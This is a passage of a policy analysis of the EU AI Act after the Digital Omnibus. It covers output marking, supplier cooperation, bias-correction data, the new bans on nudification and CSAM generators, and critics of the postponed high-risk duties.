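The softer wording on AI literacy is a compromise between the old duty and the Commission's attempt to abolish it. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

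None of these duties addresses the main worry about a recruitment tool, which is that it might rank people unfairly. The office can't yet demand good training data, logs or human oversight, because those requirements are in the postponed part of Chapter III.

It is less clear whether the company must report serious incidents involving the tool. The duties to report such incidents and to register systems in the EU database were not postponed and formally started on 2 August 2026. But both depend on Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk and was postponed. The AI Office would therefore have a weak case if it demanded an incident report about the tool in early 2027. The company must still report serious incidents involving its model, so the office might learn of a failure in the tool if the model caused it.

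### Marking generated content

The marking duty is one of several rules on systems that also affect model developers. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing, or that do not substantially change the user's input, are exempt.

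A system launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark its output from the first day. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period, until 2 February 2027, for systems already on sale. Parliament wanted three months, according to EPRS, and the final law allows four, until 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) lists official help for companies, including guidelines, a code of practice and three studies of marking techniques.

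A company that licenses only a model has no duty to mark its output, because Article 50(2) covers only systems. Its customers do, and they may be unable to comply well without its help. Information attached to a text file is lost when someone copies the words into an email. A more durable method slightly steers the model's choice of words into a pattern that a detector can recognise, but this requires control over how the model generates text. Customers that use the model through the developer's servers usually lack that control, so developers can expect requests to build marking into the model.

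### Helping customers with high-risk systems

The omnibus extended Article 25(4), which covers written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, to name suppliers of AI models. It also introduced fines for breaches. The same change allows fines against a company that refuses to help a customer who has lawfully turned its chatbot into a high-risk system, unless the company had clearly ruled out that use.

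The new clause on fines covers "providers and operators". A company that supplies a general-purpose model is a provider under the Act, so it can clearly be fined. A firm that supplies only a data-cleaning tool is not clearly a provider or an operator, so it might not be.

This seems to give national authorities a new role in dealing with model developers. Article 25(4) is in Chapter III, so the national authority that supervises the recruitment firm's tool could apparently also fine the model's unrelated developer for refusing to agree on the help the firm needs. The authority could do this even though it has no power over the model itself. A developer with customers in many countries could face several authorities that disagree about how much help is necessary.

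If the recruitment firm launches a new tool on 2 December 2027, it has to comply fully on the same day that its model supplier's duty to cooperate starts. But the firm needs information about the model earlier, while it tests the tool and documents its risks, which could take many months. It would be sensible for the firm to write the supplier's help into the licence contract now, while it can still choose another supplier.

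### Sensitive data for correcting bias

Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias, and model developers have been able to rely on it since 27 July 2026. The final law restored the requirement that this use be "strictly necessary", which the Commission had wanted to relax. For general-purpose models, the bias must also be likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. The article does not require anyone to look for bias.

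The conditions narrow the permission. Suppose the model company wants to know whether its model ranks applicants differently by ethnic origin. It may use real data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. With a language model, the company can often write thousands of artificial CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings, so it may not need real data. Real data would be easier to justify if the bias came from subtler patterns, such as career breaks or school names, that artificial CVs might miss.

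Companies also cannot share the data, so a recruitment firm could not give the model company information on its applicants' origins to help correct the model. The firm would have to run the tests itself and report the results.

Under recital 9, providers of high-risk systems can rely on the article before their other duties start. The model company can therefore check its recruitment tool for bias before December 2027, although the high-risk rules do not yet require it to.

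### The new bans and image models

Two new bans in Article 5 started to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Unlike the marking duty, the bans gave no extra time to systems already on the market.

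A company may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to generate such material. It also may not sell a general image generator that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating such material.

The second rule for sellers matters most to model developers, because it can apply to a product that nobody designed for abuse. The examples of safeguards in recital 12 include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company does not break the law merely because one user gets round its filters, but it must correct misuse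 that it observes or that others report, using measures that are reasonable for the way it distributes the system.

The bans apply to systems, so a developer that publishes only a model's weights is probably not directly liable, but a company that adds an interface and offers the result as an app is. That company can filter prompts and outputs but usually cannot clean the original training data, so it may prefer a model whose developer has already cleaned its data. The model's developer also has to assess any systemic risks under Article 55, which could include this kind of abuse if the model is capable enough.

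Testing these safeguards raises a legal problem because testers may have to try to make a system produce illegal images. Recital 13 allows for legitimate testing where national law recognises a defence for it. A developer with testers in several countries would need to check the law in each.

The ban on nudification tools followed a scandal about Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. Earlier in 2026, users could generate thousands of nude images of people with it, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The newspaper reported that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. Without one, a small nudification app built on someone else's model could escape enforcement there, because only a national authority can pursue it. The AI Office would still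 supervise Grok, because xAI built it on its own model.

### Criticism of the delay

Consumer groups objected from the start. Agustín Reyna, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, described the whole proposal as deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", Kroet reported. That description fits the delay for high-risk systems less well, because the delay helps a small recruitment firm as much as a large developer, and the largest developers got no delay for their models.

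The more serious objection concerns people affected by high-risk systems in the meantime. Suppose a new recruitment tool goes on sale in October 2026 and unfairly rejects an applicant in spring 2027. Under the original deadlines, its provider would have had to examine its data for bias, and the employer would have had to assign someone to oversee it. The European Commission argued that its proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the scope of the rules and the requirements for systems stayed the same. That argument addresses what the rules will require once they apply, but they would not help the applicant in 2027.

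A better reply is that EU laws on discrimination and data protection already apply to recruitment, as do the AI Act's bans. An applicant can sue an employer that discriminates, whether or not the AI Act classifies its software as high-risk. But applicants first have to suspect that something went wrong, and it is hard to prove how a ranking tool reached its result. The postponed duties on logs and documentation would have helped with this.

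The delay can also have effects after December 2027. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said that the delay and Article 111 together created "a loophole" for high-risk systems sold before the new deadline. The exemption for older systems existed before the omnibus, but it covered only systems on the market by 2 August 2026. The omnibus moved that cut-off to the new start dates, which gave recruitment tools and other Annex III systems 16 more months to qualify. For AI in Annex I products, the cut-off moved by two years, to August 2028, although the duties themselves moved by only one year.

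Lagodinsky's objection is largely right, and it weakens the claim that the omnibus changed only the timing. How much it matters depends on how often companies redesign their products. A tool built on a general-purpose model may have to change when the developer retires that model, so its exemption might last only a year or two. A simple scoring system that works well enough could stay on the market unchanged for much longer. Its provider would have a reason to avoid significant improvements, since they would trigger the high-risk duties.

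Others criticised the delay for doing too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the omnibus "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time. Her criticism is fair for the high-risk requirements, most of which are unchanged. If they are too heavy, companies will face the same burden in December 2027. But if the main problem was that companies had no standards to follow, the delay gives them the time they needed, provided that the standards arrive.

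Part of the extra time has already passed, and some of the support will come late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, which leaves three months before the duties start for recruitment tools. At the start of December 2026, Belgium's parliament had yet to vote on the law that would name the supervisory authorities, and no date had been set, according to The Brussels Times. If the standards are also late, the Commission cannot postpone the duties on its own. It would have to propose another law, and the European Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it before 2 December 2027.
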